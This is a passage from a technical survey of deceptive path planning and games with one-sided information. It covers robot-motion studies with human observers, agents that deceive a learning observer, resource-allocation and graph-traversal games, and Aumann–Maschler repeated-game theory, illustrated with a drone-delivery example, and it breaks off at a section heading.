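Most of the studies above treat each trip as a first encounter, but in Dragan and colleagues' last study, each of the 51 people left after exclusions watched the disc make six trips. They guessed the goal halfway through each trip and then saw where the disc went. The disc always exaggerated for one group and was always ambiguous for another.

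On the first trip, exaggeration fooled everyone and ambiguity fooled about 40% of people. By the sixth, exaggeration had lost much of its effect and was significantly less deceptive than ambiguity. With only two goals, and a disc whose movement always suggested the wrong one, people could identify the right goal by choosing the other. Over all six trips, the two strategies did not differ significantly.

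The third group saw a mixture of honest and deceptive trips. Dragan and colleagues describe each trip as a zero-sum game in which the robot either points to its true goal or lies, and the person either believes it or assumes the opposite. At equilibrium, the robot lies at random half the time, so the person is wrong half the time whatever they do. The robot always lied on the first trip, because nobody expects a lie then, and followed the equilibrium strategy afterwards.

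This fooled people significantly more often over the six trips than either fixed strategy. Part of the advantage came from the particular sequence, in which the disc lied on trips 1, 2, 4 and 6. Someone who believed it every time would have been wrong on four of the six trips (67%), whereas one certain lie followed by five fair coin tosses would give 58% on average. Many participants still believed the disc on the sixth trip, apparently because its honest trips had restored some trust. Dragan and colleagues expect the advantage over ambiguity to disappear in a much longer series.

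*Repeated Deceptive Path Planning against Learnable Observer*, by Shiyue Cao and colleagues, extends the series to 400 trips and replaces the person with a neural network. The network reads the agent's positions in order and gives a probability for each of five goals. It first trains on shortest paths, so it begins by assuming honesty. On each trip it sees somewhere between 40% and 60% of the route before predicting the goal. Afterwards it learns the whole route and the true goal $G^\star$, and adjusts its parameters slightly to reduce the error

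$$-\log P(G^\star \mid \text{route}).$$

The error is 2.3 if the observer gave the true goal a probability of 0.1, but only 0.1 if it gave 0.9, so a successful deception causes a large correction.

The 2021 ambiguity method deceived this observer well at first, but its routes hardly changed, so the observer gradually learned which early movements led to which goal. The same happened to Lewis and Miller's method. By the last trip, the observer recognised both agents' goals early in the route, although the agents would still have fooled a fixed observer of the kind they were designed for.

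An agent that adjusted its policy after every trip also became less effective at deceiving the observer over time. It adapted to the observer it had just met, but by the next trip the observer had learned from that encounter too. Cao and colleagues tried to remove this lag by having their agent also adjust, after every two trips, the starting policy for its trip-by-trip changes, so that it does well after making those changes. In their experiments, this agent kept the observer's probability for the true goal lower than any other method did throughout the 400 trips, though its routes were slightly longer. When they added a pirate guided by the observer, every agent was caught more often as the observer gained experience, but the increase was slowest for this agent.

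Cao and colleagues argue that the second update lets the agent anticipate what the observer will learn. Their proof relies on a second-order term that describes how a change in the route changes the observer's next correction. But the program they ran leaves out second-order terms to save computation, so it is unclear how much of its success comes from anticipation. The agent's routes also became much more varied, which would make them harder to learn even without anticipation. The experiments did not include an agent that mixed honest and deceptive routes at random, as Dragan and colleagues' disc did, which would have been a useful comparison.

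After each trip, the agent also receives the exact probabilities that the observer gave to all five goals, which is help a real agent would rarely get. A drone operator, for example, would usually find out only whether there had been an ambush, and perhaps where.

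## What changes when the observer can act and expects to be deceived?

A false belief harms an observer only if it leads to a worse decision. Lewis and Miller's agent sometimes took a detour that made the simulated pirate less sure of the true goal, but the pirate still headed for it. A score based on beliefs alone would count that detour as a success. To tell whether a detour is worth taking, the agent has to know what the observer can do and which beliefs would change the observer's choice.

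### What is a sighting worth to the observer?

Suppose the attacker can jam the approach to one depot, which adds 15 minutes to a flight there, but must place the jammer while the drone is still on its way. Six flights in ten go to the harbour and four to the hospital. A direct flight to either depot takes 10 minutes, but it reveals its destination before the attacker has to choose, so the attacker jams that depot and the flight takes 25. A shared route takes 13 minutes, and the attacker cannot tell a harbour flight on it from a hospital flight until the jammer is in place.

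If every flight takes the shared route, the attacker jams the harbour because it is the likelier destination. Harbour flights then take 28 minutes and hospital flights 13, for an average of 22. The 3-minute improvement comes from the *value of information*, which is how much better the observer could do if it knew the agent's private information. An attacker who knows the destination delays every flight by 15 minutes, while one who doesn't delays only six in ten, for an average delay of 9 minutes. The information is therefore worth 6 minutes to the attacker, and withholding it requires a 3-minute detour, which leaves a net gain of 3 minutes.

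If nine flights in ten went to the harbour, the same information would be worth only 1.5 minutes, because the attacker would nearly always jam the right depot anyway. The detour would then add more time than it saved on average. A planner designed for a passive observer could easily take it anyway, since the shared route hides the destination just as well as before. A worst-case planner assumes that the jammer will be in its way whatever it does, so it always flies direct and averages at least 25 minutes. Planning by value of information does better than both when hiding the destination changes the attacker's decision often enough to make up for the time the detour adds, which in this example requires the harbour's share of flights to be below 80%.

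In general, let $D(i,g)$ be the harm that intervention $i$ does to an agent with goal $g$, and let $o$ be what the observer has seen when it chooses. The value of that sighting is

$$\sum_o \max_i \sum_g \Pr(g,o)\,D(i,g)\;-\;\max_i \sum_g \Pr(g)\,D(i,g).$$

The first term is the harm the observer can do if it chooses after the sighting, and the second is the harm it can do by relying on its prior. The same formula applies whether the observer closes a road or slows it, because only $D$ changes.

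A linear program can handle the maximum inside the sum. If the observer sees only where the agent is at one moment, $\Pr(g,o)$ is the prior for $g$ multiplied by the probability that an agent with that goal is at $o$. Savas and colleagues' programs for fooling the maximum-entropy observer use expected visits of this kind as variables. The program needs one more variable for each possible sighting, and that variable must be at least as large as the expected harm from each intervention. Minimising the sum of these variables and the travel time gives the best policy. If the observer remembers the whole journey, the program becomes much larger because each history needs its own variables.

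In the jamming example, the solution sends all the hospital flights and two thirds of the harbour flights along the shared route. This lowers the average from 22 minutes to 21.4. The other harbour flights would have met the jammer on either route, so the detour would not have helped them.

It also removes a conflict between the flights. When all of them took the shared route, a harbour flight needed 28 minutes instead of the 25 it would have taken flying direct. If harbour flights left the shared route to save time, the attacker would learn to treat that route as a sign that a flight was going to the hospital. A stable plan must give neither side a reason to change, which makes this a problem for game theory.

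### An observer who prepares for the worst

In *The Eater and the Mover Game*, Rostobaya, Guan and colleagues (2023) study an observer who acts at every step and doesn't estimate the agent's goal. A Mover walks across an open grid to collect bananas at one of two places, and an Eater doesn't know which. After each of the Mover's steps, the Eater eats one banana at either place or half a banana at each. The Mover wants as few bananas as possible to be eaten at its goal. The Eater maximises the number it is sure to have eaten at the Mover's goal, whichever place that is.

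Every step is either ambiguous, changing the Mover's distances to both goals equally, or explicit, bringing the Mover closer to one goal and farther from the other. In equilibrium, the Mover takes a shortest path and makes all its ambiguous steps first. After an explicit step, the Eater eats at the goal the Mover approached. After an ambiguous step, the Eater adds the number of bananas already eaten at each goal to the Mover's remaining distance from that goal, and eats where the total is smaller. If the totals are equal, it eats half a banana at each.

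For example, suppose both goals are 6 steps north of the Mover, one 4 steps to the west and the other 4 steps to the east. The western goal is the true one. An Eater who knew this would eat 10 bananas there. If the Mover goes north first, the Eater splits its first 6 bananas evenly between the goals and then eats 4 at the western goal, for a total of 7 there. Going west first would raise that total to 9, because the Eater would learn the direction at once and keep eating at the western goal for most of the trip.

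Exaggeration doesn't help here. If the Mover begins with one step east, then goes north and finally west, the Eater gets 7.5 bananas at the true goal. The Mover has to undo its step towards the decoy later, which gives the Eater an extra banana. Rostobaya and colleagues prove that ambiguity still helps the Mover against this cautious Eater, but exaggeration never does. The result depends on the Eater being so cautious that it would prepare equally for both goals even if one were far more likely.

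### Following the agent's progress

In the 2025 game that Rostobaya and colleagues built on this one, the observer uses a prior and cares about the average result. The game also allows obstacles and any road network. For each minute the agent travels, the observer receives one unit of resources and must permanently commit it to one of the two goals. In the drone story, the attacker hires one more person each minute and sends them to one of the depots. The drone's objective is to minimize the number of people waiting at its destination.

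An attacker who knew the destination would send everybody there, and the drone would take the shortest route. A depot 10 minutes away would then have 10 people waiting.

Without this knowledge, the attacker can follow a rule that requires very little memory. Let $c_t$ be the closest the drone has come so far to the likelier depot, measured in minutes of flying time, and let $w_t$ be the length of the latest leg. The attacker sends the people hired during that leg to the likelier depot with probability

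$$\frac{c_{t-1}-c_t}{w_t},$$

and otherwise to the other depot. The numerator is *new* progress, so flying away from the likelier depot and back again adds nothing. The prior matters only for deciding which depot is likelier.

Suppose the harbour is the more likely depot and is 10 minutes from the warehouse. The road network below has two junctions, A and B. The hospital is 8 minutes away by its own road, or 9 minutes through both junctions.

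| Leg | Minutes | New progress towards the harbour | Chance of sending people to the harbour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warehouse to A | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| A straight to the harbour | 8 | 8 | 1 |
| A to B | 4 | 2 | 0.5 |
| B to the harbour | 6 | 6 | 1 |
| B to the hospital | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| Warehouse straight to the hospital | 8 | 1 | 0.125 |

A harbour flight that goes straight on at A meets 2 + 8 = 10 people on average. A flight through B also meets 2 + 2 + 6 = 10 on average, even though it is in the air for 12 minutes. The average number of people sent to the harbour during a leg is the length of the leg multiplied by the probability, and this product equals the new progress. The new progress over a whole flight always adds up to the original 10 minutes.

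The only exception is a harbour flight that visits the hospital on the way. Once the drone leaves the hospital, the attacker knows its destination and sends everyone to the harbour from then on. This can increase the drone's cost but cannot reduce it. The likelier type's cost is therefore at least its shortest distance, and exactly that distance if it avoids the decoy.

On a flight to the hospital, each minute that makes no new progress towards the harbour adds one person at the hospital. The drone meets 7 people there if it flies straight. The route through A and B takes 9 minutes, one minute longer, but the drone meets only 5 people because 4 of those minutes bring it closer to the harbour.

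The rule implies that the best route for the less likely type passes through the place with the smallest total distance from the start and both goals. Here that place is B, with a total of 6 + 6 + 3 = 15 minutes, while separate routes from the warehouse would total 10 + 8 = 18 minutes. The difference of 3 is what the hospital flight saves compared with the 8 people it would meet if the attacker knew its destination. If no place has a smaller total than the warehouse itself, for instance when the depots lie in opposite directions, deception gives no benefit.

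### Why some harbour flights take the long way

Rostobaya and colleagues show that the attacker's best choice at each moment is to reinforce the depot it then considers more likely. It doesn't have to plan ahead, because the people it sends don't affect the drone's route. Splitting them between the depots is therefore reasonable only when the drone's behaviour gives the attacker reason to consider both equally likely.

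The less likely type always follows its best route, which has up to three phases:

- In Phase I, each leg brings the agent as much closer to the likelier goal as its length allows. The observer keeps its prior and reinforces that goal. In the example, this is the road from the warehouse to A.
- In Phase II, the agent makes only partial progress towards the likelier goal. The observer considers both goals equally likely and randomises. This is the road from A to B.
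- In Phase III, the agent makes no new progress towards the likelier goal. The observer knows that the less likely goal is the true one and reinforces it. This is the road from B to the hospital.

The likelier type produces the even belief in Phase II by sometimes staying on the shared path. If $b_1$ and $b_2$ are the priors for the likelier and the less likely goal, it stays until the end of Phase II with probability

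$$\frac{b_2}{b_1},$$

and otherwise leaves at the end of Phase I. With priors of 0.6 and 0.4, two thirds of the harbour flights go on to B, the same share as in the jamming example and for the same reason.

If all harbour flights went on to B, the attacker would still consider the harbour more likely and would send everyone there during those 4 minutes. A harbour flight would then meet 12 people instead of 10 and would do better to turn off at A. If no harbour flights went to B, the attacker would send everyone to the hospital during that time, and a harbour flight that went to B would meet only 8. When two thirds of harbour flights go to B, the attacker gains nothing by favouring either depot, and its even split gives harbour flights the same expected cost on both routes.

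The equilibrium average in this network is 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 5 = 8 people, compared with 9.2 if the attacker knew every destination. Rostobaya and colleagues express the value of information as a share of the fully informed result, so here it is 1.2 / 9.2, or 13%. A different prior changes how often the likelier type stays on the shared path, but the routes stay the same as long as the same goal remains likelier.

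General methods for finding such equilibria search through a tree of all possible histories, which is infinite if the agent can fly in circles. This construction instead starts with the observer's rule, finds the less likely type's best route against it, and then chooses the likelier type's probabilities so that the rule is a best reply. The procedure works on any finite map where the agent can reach both goals from every point, so every such map has an equilibrium.

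### How much does the equilibrium gain?

Rostobaya and colleagues tested the strategies on a 10 × 10 grid with obstacles and priors of 0.6 and 0.4 on the two goals. The likelier goal was 15 steps from the start. In equilibrium, the observer had committed an average of 11.4 units to the true goal by the time the agent arrived. Since the observer always commits 15 units when the likelier goal is the true one, it must have committed an average of only 6 when the less likely goal was.

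They then replaced the observer with one that used a fixed inference model. It assumed that the agent was moving efficiently towards its goal, as in the study by Dragan and colleagues, and committed everything to whichever goal looked more likely. This observer did much better against the less likely type, with an average of 15 units at that type's goal. But the more likely type's detour fooled it, lowering that type's cost from 15 to 8.33. Overall it averaged 11 units, so the equilibrium observer was about 4% better.

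That small difference doesn't show that a fixed model is almost as good, because the agent in this comparison kept playing its equilibrium strategy and didn't try to exploit the model's mistakes. If the agent knew the model, it could choose a route to trigger them.

A larger experiment used 20 × 20 grids with obstacles on 0% to 40% of the squares, and 200 random maps for each density. It compared the equilibrium paths with ambiguous and exaggerated paths generated by Dragan and colleagues' method. Against an observer who followed the progress rule, the equilibrium paths did best and the exaggerated paths did worst. By contrast, exaggeration worked better than ambiguity on people who saw a single deceptive path and had no reason to suspect it.

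On the road network, exaggeration can do worse than no deception at all. If a flight bound for the hospital visits the harbour first, it then takes 9 minutes to cross to the hospital, and during that time the attacker sends everyone to the hospital. The flight meets 9 people, one more than if it had announced its destination at the warehouse and flown straight there.

The average value of information fell as the maps became more crowded, but the results varied more from map to map. Some obstacles lengthened the shared part of the routes and made deception more valuable, while others made the routes split early. All the maps had the same start and goals, so the averages may not hold for other layouts. On a map without obstacles, the observer with the fixed model made the same choices as the equilibrium observer and did just as well.

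The agent's starting point can matter as much as the map. In one of Rostobaya and colleagues' illustrations, an agent could gain by staying on a shared path at first. From another starting point, Phases I and II disappeared, both types did best by going straight to their goals, and the value of information was zero. At the opposite extreme, the less likely goal lies on the shortest route to the more likely one, so the observer reinforces the wrong goal until the agent stops.

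### What the game leaves out

The construction assumes that there are only two goals, that every move succeeds, and that both sides agree on the prior. The last assumption matters less to the agent than it might seem. Suppose the drone operator mixes routes according to the true shares of 0.6 and 0.4, but the attacker believes that 80% of flights go to the harbour. On the stretch from A to B, the attacker will send everyone to the harbour. Harbour flights through B then meet 12 people and hospital flights only 3, but the average over all flights is still 8. In a zero-sum game, an equilibrium strategy limits the average loss whatever the opponent does. It does not protect each type separately, so a harbour pilot could still regret the detour.

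A more serious limitation is that the observer can't affect the agent's movement. It can prepare for the agent's arrival but can't close a road or slow the agent down. If it could, reinforcing the likelier goal at each moment might no longer be its best action, because each intervention would change where the agent goes later.

### When the defender has the secret

Pan, Guan and colleagues (2026), in *Asymmetric-Information Resource Allocation Games*, reverse the roles. A defender knows which of several assets is valuable, and an attacker moves across a map towards the one it thinks is valuable. At each step, the defender reinforces one asset in full view of the attacker. Reinforcing a decoy may draw the attacker away, but it leaves the valuable asset weaker.

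This version allows more than two assets and moves that may fail. It is hard to solve because the attacker's belief depends on the defender's policy, so the equations contain products of unknown quantities. Pan and colleagues remove these products by choosing different variables. For each type $\theta$, history $h$ and action $v$, the variable $z_h^\theta(v)$ combines the probability of the type, the defender's earlier choices and the random movements with the probability of choosing $v$ now. The resulting problem is linear, and dividing each variable by the total for its type and history recovers the policy. The number of histories still grows exponentially with the number of steps, so the method is better suited to short games.

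In their example on a 4 × 4 grid, the attacker's prior is 0.2 that asset 0 is real and 0.8 that asset 1 is. The defender reinforces asset 0 at the first step with probability 0.71 if asset 0 is real and 0.16 if asset 1 is. An attacker who sees asset 0 reinforced therefore raises its belief in that asset from 0.2 to 0.53. Whichever asset is real, the defender then keeps reinforcing asset 0, so the attacker learns nothing more before it reaches a fork.

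At the fork, the defender's remaining payoffs are:

| Attacker's choice | Asset 0 is real | Asset 1 is real |
|---|---|---|
| Go to asset 0 | −19 | 1 |
| Go to asset 1 | 4 | −25 |

At a belief of 0.53, the defender's average cost is about 9.6 whichever choice the attacker makes, so the attacker has no reason to prefer either. The balance point is not 0.5 because the stakes differ between the assets. A deception score that is highest at maximum uncertainty would therefore favor a belief of 0.5, slightly off the balance point.

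The defender's average payoff over the whole game is −16.68, compared with −20.6 if the attacker knew the real asset. Pan and colleagues attribute this 19% improvement to "purposeful deception", as opposed to "deception for the sake of deception", which maximises a separate score whether or not that helps the defender.

Much of the benefit of deception comes from preventing the attacker from exploiting an honest defender. If the attacker sticks to its equilibrium strategy, a defender who openly reinforces the real asset at every step also gets −16.68. But an attacker who expected this honesty would identify the real asset from the first move and reduce the defender's payoff to −20.6. So the defender has to use decoys often enough that the attacker can't trust what it sees.

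### When the observer can change the roads

In *Deception and Counter Deception in Adversarial Graph Traversal Game*, Rostobaya, Berneburg and Shishika (2026) study an agent that tries to reach its goal at the lowest cost. After each of the agent's moves, the adversary can switch to another version of the map in which some roads have higher costs. Some versions are available only after others, so an intervention can take several steps or be impossible to undo.

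In one example, the only secret is the agent's goal, which is one of two with prior probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4. If the adversary knew the goal, the expected cost would be 19.6. Secrecy lowers it to 14.51, so the value of information is 26%. The likelier type takes its usual route 89% of the time and otherwise imitates the other type. The less likely type imitates the likelier one 81% of the time. Both types therefore randomise, whereas only the likelier type did in Rostobaya and colleagues' 2025 game. The adversary also has to choose at random between two high-cost maps before the routes separate.

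The adversary can also have a secret, such as which roads it can block. In a second example, the agent's goal is known, but the adversary has one of two sets of capabilities, with probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2. Both types begin with the same change to the map, although the rarer type could do more immediate damage with a different one. The agent therefore learns nothing about which type it faces and has to choose a route using the prior probabilities. One route has a cost of 14 against the common type and 29 against the rare type, for an average of 17. The other has costs of 53 and 17, for an average of 45.8, so the agent takes the first route even when it faces the rare type.

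The agent's belief stays at 0.8 throughout this stage. The adversary does better by leaving that belief unchanged than by making its two types look equally likely, which would leave the agent as uncertain as possible. Its strategy would score poorly as deception under the ambiguity cost that Savas and colleagues used.

Games in which both sides have secrets are hard to solve, and this one has no fixed length. Rostobaya and colleagues start with one simple strategy for each side. The agent follows the route that would be shortest if every road were at its maximum length, and the adversary leaves the map unchanged. The algorithm solves the small game restricted to the available strategies, calculates each side's best reply in the full game, and adds those replies to the available strategies. It repeats these steps until neither side can gain more than a chosen small amount by switching strategies.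 The initial strategies ensure that the agent always arrives, so every calculation is finite, and Rostobaya and colleagues prove that the algorithm stops after a finite number of rounds.

On their example map, the agent's expected cost depends on who has a secret:

| What the opponent does not know | Agent's expected cost |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 18.76 |
| The agent's goal | 14.7 |
| The adversary's capabilities | 20.3 |
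| Both | 18.41 |

Hiding the goal lowers the agent's cost by 4.06 when it knows what the adversary can do, but by 1.89 when it doesn't. An agent that is unsure which roads may become expensive has to choose a route partly for safety, which leaves it less freedom to mislead. Rostobaya and colleagues tested this by using the agent's strategy from the game with two secrets against an adversary with known capabilities. It improved on a strategy without deception by 0.32, compared with 4.06 for the strategy designed for that situation.

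The adversary's secret becomes more valuable at the same time. It adds 1.54 to the agent's cost when the goal is known and 3.71 when the goal is hidden. Rostobaya and colleagues prove that adding a second secret to the game can never make both sides' secrets more valuable. The proof is arithmetic on the four costs in the table and holds on any map, but it doesn't determine which side will benefit.

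## When should a player hide private information, and for how long?

The agents in the previous games make one trip and have nothing left to hide once they arrive. An operator who flies every day has a longer-lasting problem, because each flight that uses a secret also reveals it to anyone watching. The mathematicians Robert Aumann and Michael Maschler studied this trade-off between 1966 and 1968 in reports for the US Arms Control and Disarmament Agency, when neither side in the arms race was sure what weapons the other had. According to Sorin, in *Reviews and Comments*, the reports were very hard to obtain until they were published as a book, *Repeated Games with Incomplete Information* (1995).

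In their basic model, Nature draws one of several payoff tables and shows it to only one of two players. The same table applies every day. The players choose simultaneously and then see each other's choices, but the uninformed player need not see the payoffs. The game is zero-sum, and both players care about the average daily payoff over a long time. Renault (2018), in an encyclopedia article also called *Repeated Games with Incomplete Information*, works through three small examples, which fit the drone story well.

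### Never use it, use it at once, or use part of it

Suppose only one of the two depots pays for its supplies, and only the operator knows which. Each day the drone flies to one depot and the attacker guards one. The operator earns 1 if the drone reaches the paying depot while the attacker is guarding the other, and 0 otherwise:

$$\text{hospital pays: }\begin{pmatrix}1&0\\0&0\end{pmatrix},\qquad \text{harbour pays: }\begin{pmatrix}0&0\\0&1\end{pmatrix}.$$

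The rows are flights to the hospital and to the harbour. The attacker guards the harbour in the left column and the hospital in the right one.

If both depots are equally likely to be the one with the payoff, a drone that flies straight to it earns 0.5 on average on the first day, but the attacker guards that depot from then on and the operator earns nothing more. An operator who ignores the private information and chooses a depot by coin toss each morning earns only 0.25 a day on average, but can do so indefinitely. The two strategies have earned the same total after two days, and the coin toss earns more over any longer period.

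More generally, let $p$ be the probability that the hospital pays. An operator who acts as if it knew only $p$ is playing the average of the two tables, weighted by $p$ and $1-p$. The value of that average game is the *non-revealing value* $u(p)$, which here is $p(1-p)$. The operator can't do better than this in the long run, so it should never use its information. (If it knows which day is the last, it can toss a coin until then and fly to the paying depot on the final day. Over $T$ days that raises the average by $1/4T$.)

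The advice reverses if every payoff changes sign. Suppose one depot is exposed to ambush and the other is safe, and the operator loses 1 if the drone flies to the exposed depot while the attacker is waiting there. Choosing a depot by coin toss loses 0.25 a day on average, and in general $u(p)=-p(1-p)$. Flying to the safe depot every day loses nothing. The attacker soon works out which depot is safe but cannot exploit this, so the operator should use its information at once.

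In the last game, neither approach works. The tables are

$$\text{hospital pays: }\begin{pmatrix}4&0&2\\4&0&-2\end{pmatrix},\qquad \text{harbour pays: }\begin{pmatrix}0&4&-2\\0&4&2\end{pmatrix}.$$

The drone again chooses between the hospital and the harbour, but the attacker can now raid the harbour, raid the hospital or raid neither. In the drone story, the operator's payoffs are:

| Attacker's choice | Drone is at the paying depot | Drone is at the other depot |
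|---|---|---|
| Raid the paying depot | 0 | 0 |
| Raid the other depot | 4 | 4 |
| Raid neither | 2 | −2 |

If the drone always flies to the paying depot, the attacker raids that depot every day and the operator gets 0. If the operator chooses the depot by coin toss each day, the attacker raids neither depot and the operator again averages 0.

The operator does better by using its information once, imperfectly. Before the first flight, it picks the paying depot with probability 3/4 and the other with probability 1/4, then flies to the chosen depot every day. After seeing the first flight, the attacker can infer that the drone went to the paying depot with probability 3/4. Later flights reveal nothing more, because the drone repeats its first choice whichever depot pays. If the attacker raids the depot the drone visits, the operator gets 4 × 1/4 = 1 on average. If it raids neither, the operator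 gets 2 × 3/4 − 2 × 1/4 = 1. Raiding the other depot would give the operator 3. The operator is therefore sure of an average of 1, although one time in four it spends the whole game flying to a depot that doesn't pay.

### The concave envelope

Aumann and Maschler's theorem gives the long-run value of any such game. It is the *concave envelope* of $u$, the lowest concave function that is nowhere below $u$:

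$$\operatorname{cav}u(p)=\max\Big\{\sum_s\lambda_s\,u(p_s)\;:\;\sum_s\lambda_s\,p_s=p\Big\}.$$

Here the $\lambda_s$ are probabilities that add up to 1, and the $p_s$ are the beliefs that the uninformed player may end up with. The envelope has the shape of a string pulled tight over the top of the graph of $u$.

In the raid game, $u(p)$ is the smallest of $4p$, $4(1-p)$ and $|4p-2|$. Its graph looks like an M, with peaks of height 1 at $p=1/4$ and $p=3/4$ and a dip to 0 at $p=1/2$. The string runs straight from peak to peak, so its height at $p=1/2$ is 1, and the operator should create the beliefs at the two peaks. In the delivery game, $p(1-p)$ is already concave, so the string follows the graph and the operator has no reason to change the attacker's belief. In the exposed-depot game, $-p(1-p)$ is zero at $p=0$ and $p=1$ and dips below zero in between, so the string touches the graph only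 at those two points, where the attacker knows the operator's private information.

The informed player can create any set of beliefs whose average is the prior. Aumann and Maschler called this result the *splitting lemma*. To produce belief $p_s$ with probability $\lambda_s$, a player of type $k$ takes action $s$ with probability

$$\frac{\lambda_s\,p_s^k}{p^k},$$

where $p^k$ and $p_s^k$ are the prior and new probabilities of that type. In the raid game, an operator whose hospital pays chooses the hospital with probability (1/2 × 3/4) / (1/2) = 3/4. The path-planning equilibrium, in which only some of the likelier type stay on the shared path, splits a prior of 0.6 in the same way, into 1 one time in five and 0.5 otherwise.

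If the observer knows the agent's strategy, the condition on the average means that the agent can control how far the observer's beliefs spread out but can't shift their average in its favour. A feint that makes the observer too confident in the wrong depot on some days must leave the observer better informed on others.

The informed player cannot earn more than the envelope by using its secret a little every day. Renault's proof relies on a limit to how much a belief can move. The expected sum of the squared changes in $p$ over the whole game is at most $p(1-p)$. If $p$ starts at 1/2, it changes by 0.1 or more at most 25 times on average, however long the game lasts. The belief therefore hardly moves on nearly all days, which means that the informed player is acting almost as if it had no information and earning little more than $u$ at the current belief.

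The same argument gives a bound for a game of $T$ days, whose value $v_T$ satisfies

$$\operatorname{cav}u(p)\;\le\; v_T(p)\;\le\;\operatorname{cav}u(p)+\frac{M}{\sqrt T}\sum_k\sqrt{p^k(1-p^k)},$$

with $M$ for the largest payoff in absolute size. In the raid game with even odds, the operator can average at most 1.4 over 100 days and 1.1 over 1,600. Renault also shows that the average value never rises when the game gets longer, so a secret is worth most per day to someone who will need it only briefly.

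### How to play against a possible bluff

Suppose the attacker in the raid game waits for the drone's first flight. On half of the later days it raids the depot the drone visited first, and on the rest it raids neither. This holds the operator's average payoff to 1 if the drone keeps flying to the same depot. But the operator can send the drone to the non-paying depot on the first day and to the paying one afterwards. The operator then gets 4 when the attacker raids the wrong depot and 2 when it raids neither, an average of 3. The attacker's strategy fails because it relies on a belief that is correct only if the operator plays as expected.

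Aumann and Maschler's solution doesn't require the attacker to form beliefs about which depot pays. After each day the attacker can work out what the operator would have earned if the paying depot were the hospital and if it were the harbour. It keeps a running average for each case and chooses its next action to bring down whichever average is too high. A theorem by David Blackwell on games with several payoffs at once guarantees that the attacker can push both averages in the raid game to 1 or below, apart from an error that shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt T$. Bluffing gains the operator nothing, because the attacker's play doesn't depend on what it infers about the paying depot from the drone's flights.

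This defence needs an attacker who stays in the game and remembers it. *Repeated Games with Incomplete Information and Short-Run Players* (Waizmann, 2022) replaces the uninformed player with a series of short-lived ones. The value is still the concave envelope if each of them sees everything that happened before, but the informed player can sometimes earn strictly more if they see past actions imperfectly. An attacker who changes its guards every week and keeps poor records may therefore be easier to exploit than the theorem implies.

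The theorem also assumes that the secret never changes. *Solving Two-State Markov Games with Incomplete Information on One Side* (Ashkenazi-Golan, Rainer and Solan, 2019) lets the true table switch from time to time, unseen by the uninformed player. Information then goes out of date, and the uninformed player's belief drifts towards the long-run average. The informed player usually has to release information repeatedly, whereas with a fixed table it can release everything it means to on the first day. It releases information every day in the exposed-depot game but still never does in the delivery game, where its daily earnings follow $u$ as the belief drifts.

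The general solution divides the possible beliefs into ranges where the informed player reveals nothing and ranges where it avoids letting the belief settle. Suppose an operator wants to keep the attacker's belief out of the range from 1/4 to 3/4, and the belief is at 3/4 and drifting down. The operator can hold it there by switching depots with a small probability each day, chosen so that a switch drops the belief to 1/4. Each day without a switch is then slight evidence that nothing has changed, which cancels the drift. The belief stays at 3/4 until a switch happens, at a random time, and drops it to 1/4.

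### Secrets in a moving system

In a repeated game, a player's choice in one round doesn't change the payoff table in the next, but where a drone flies now determines what it can reach later. A *differential game* models two players who steer a system continuously. Pierre Cardaliaguet extended Aumann and Maschler's theory to such games in 2007. Cardaliaguet and Rainer, in *Stochastic differential games with asymmetric information*, prove that a value also exists when random disturbances affect the motion.

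Ghimire, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *State-Constrained Zero-Sum Differential Games with One-Sided Information*, explain how to compute the value. In this literature the informed player usually minimises a cost, so everything turns upside down and the concave envelope becomes a convex one, the highest convex function that is nowhere above the original. Let $V(t,x,p)$ be the expected remaining cost at time $t$, when the system is in state $x$ and the uninformed player's belief is $p$. At the final time it is the average of the types' final costs. For each earlier step of length $\tau$,

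$$V(t,x,p)=\operatorname{Vex}_p\Big\{\min_a\max_b\big[V(t+\tau,\;x+\tau f(x,a,b),\;p)+\tau\,\ell(a,b)\big]\Big\}.$$

Here $a$ and $b$ are the two players' controls, $f$ gives the motion and $\ell$ is the running cost. The part inside the braces is the Bellman equation for an informed player who reveals nothing during this step. $\operatorname{Vex}_p$ takes the convex envelope over all beliefs. If this lowers the cost at the current belief, the informed player should split that belief now, using the probabilities from the splitting lemma. Otherwise, the player should reveal nothing for another step.

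Because the envelope must be recalculated at every moment and position, the best time to reveal something may come in the middle of the game, and there may be several such times. The informed player never needs to mix more actions at one moment than there are types, while the uninformed player may need one more. As in the raid game, the uninformed player's strategy doesn't use a belief. Instead, the player tracks a number for each type, equal to the cost that type could still achieve by playing its best reply, and deducts the running cost as the game goes on.

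### Hexner's homing game

G. Hexner solved a game of this kind in 1979, long before the general theory existed. Two players move towards a target that is at one of two opposite points, $z$ or $-z$. Only one player knows which, and that player wants to finish closer to the target than the other does. Both are penalized for their control effort. The dynamics are linear and the costs quadratic, so if both players knew the target, each would have an ordinary LQ problem.

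Hexner showed that each player's decision comes down to a single number $\tilde\theta_i$, the point for which player $i$ steers. It is 1 for $z$, −1 for $-z$ and 0 for the midpoint. With $\theta$ for the true target, the part of the cost that depends on information is

$$\mathbb{E}\int_0^T\big[(\tilde\theta_1-\theta)^2\,d_1(t)-(\tilde\theta_2-\theta)^2\,d_2(t)\big]\,dt.$$

The functions $d_1$ and $d_2$ come from the players' Riccati equations and measure how much each loses at time $t$ by steering for the wrong point. If both targets are equally likely, an informed player who is hiding steers for the midpoint and so does the opponent, and the cost changes at the rate $d_1-d_2$. Once the informed player reveals the target, both steer for it and this part of the cost stops changing. The best time to reveal the target is therefore the time $t_r$ at which

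$$\int_0^{t}(d_1-d_2)\,ds$$

is smallest.

Suppose that for the first 4 minutes, steering for the midpoint sets the drone back by 1 a minute and the attacker by 3. After that, it sets the drone back by 4 a minute and the attacker by 2. The drone gains 8 by hiding for 4 minutes and loses 2 for every further minute, so it should turn towards its target after 4 minutes. Now suppose the rates change again after 6 minutes, to 1 for the drone and 4 for the attacker, and hiding brings no further gain after 8 minutes. The drone's total gain is then 8 after 4 minutes, 4 after 6 and 10 after 8. It should keep hiding through the 2 minutes of losses, because once it reveals its target, it can't hide it again when the rates improve.

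Ghimire and colleagues get the same answer from the recursion. If the probabilities of the two targets are $p$ and $1-p$, the value of continuing to hide is $4p(1-p)$ multiplied by the part of the integral still to come. While that part is negative, the value is convex in $p$ and the informed player should hide, as in the delivery game. When that part is positive, the value is concave in $p$, its convex envelope is zero everywhere and the player should reveal everything, as in the exposed-depot game. Partial revelation is never the best choice with a curve of this shape, so the player in Hexner's game reveals everything at a single moment.

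### What a solver finds when the formula no longer works

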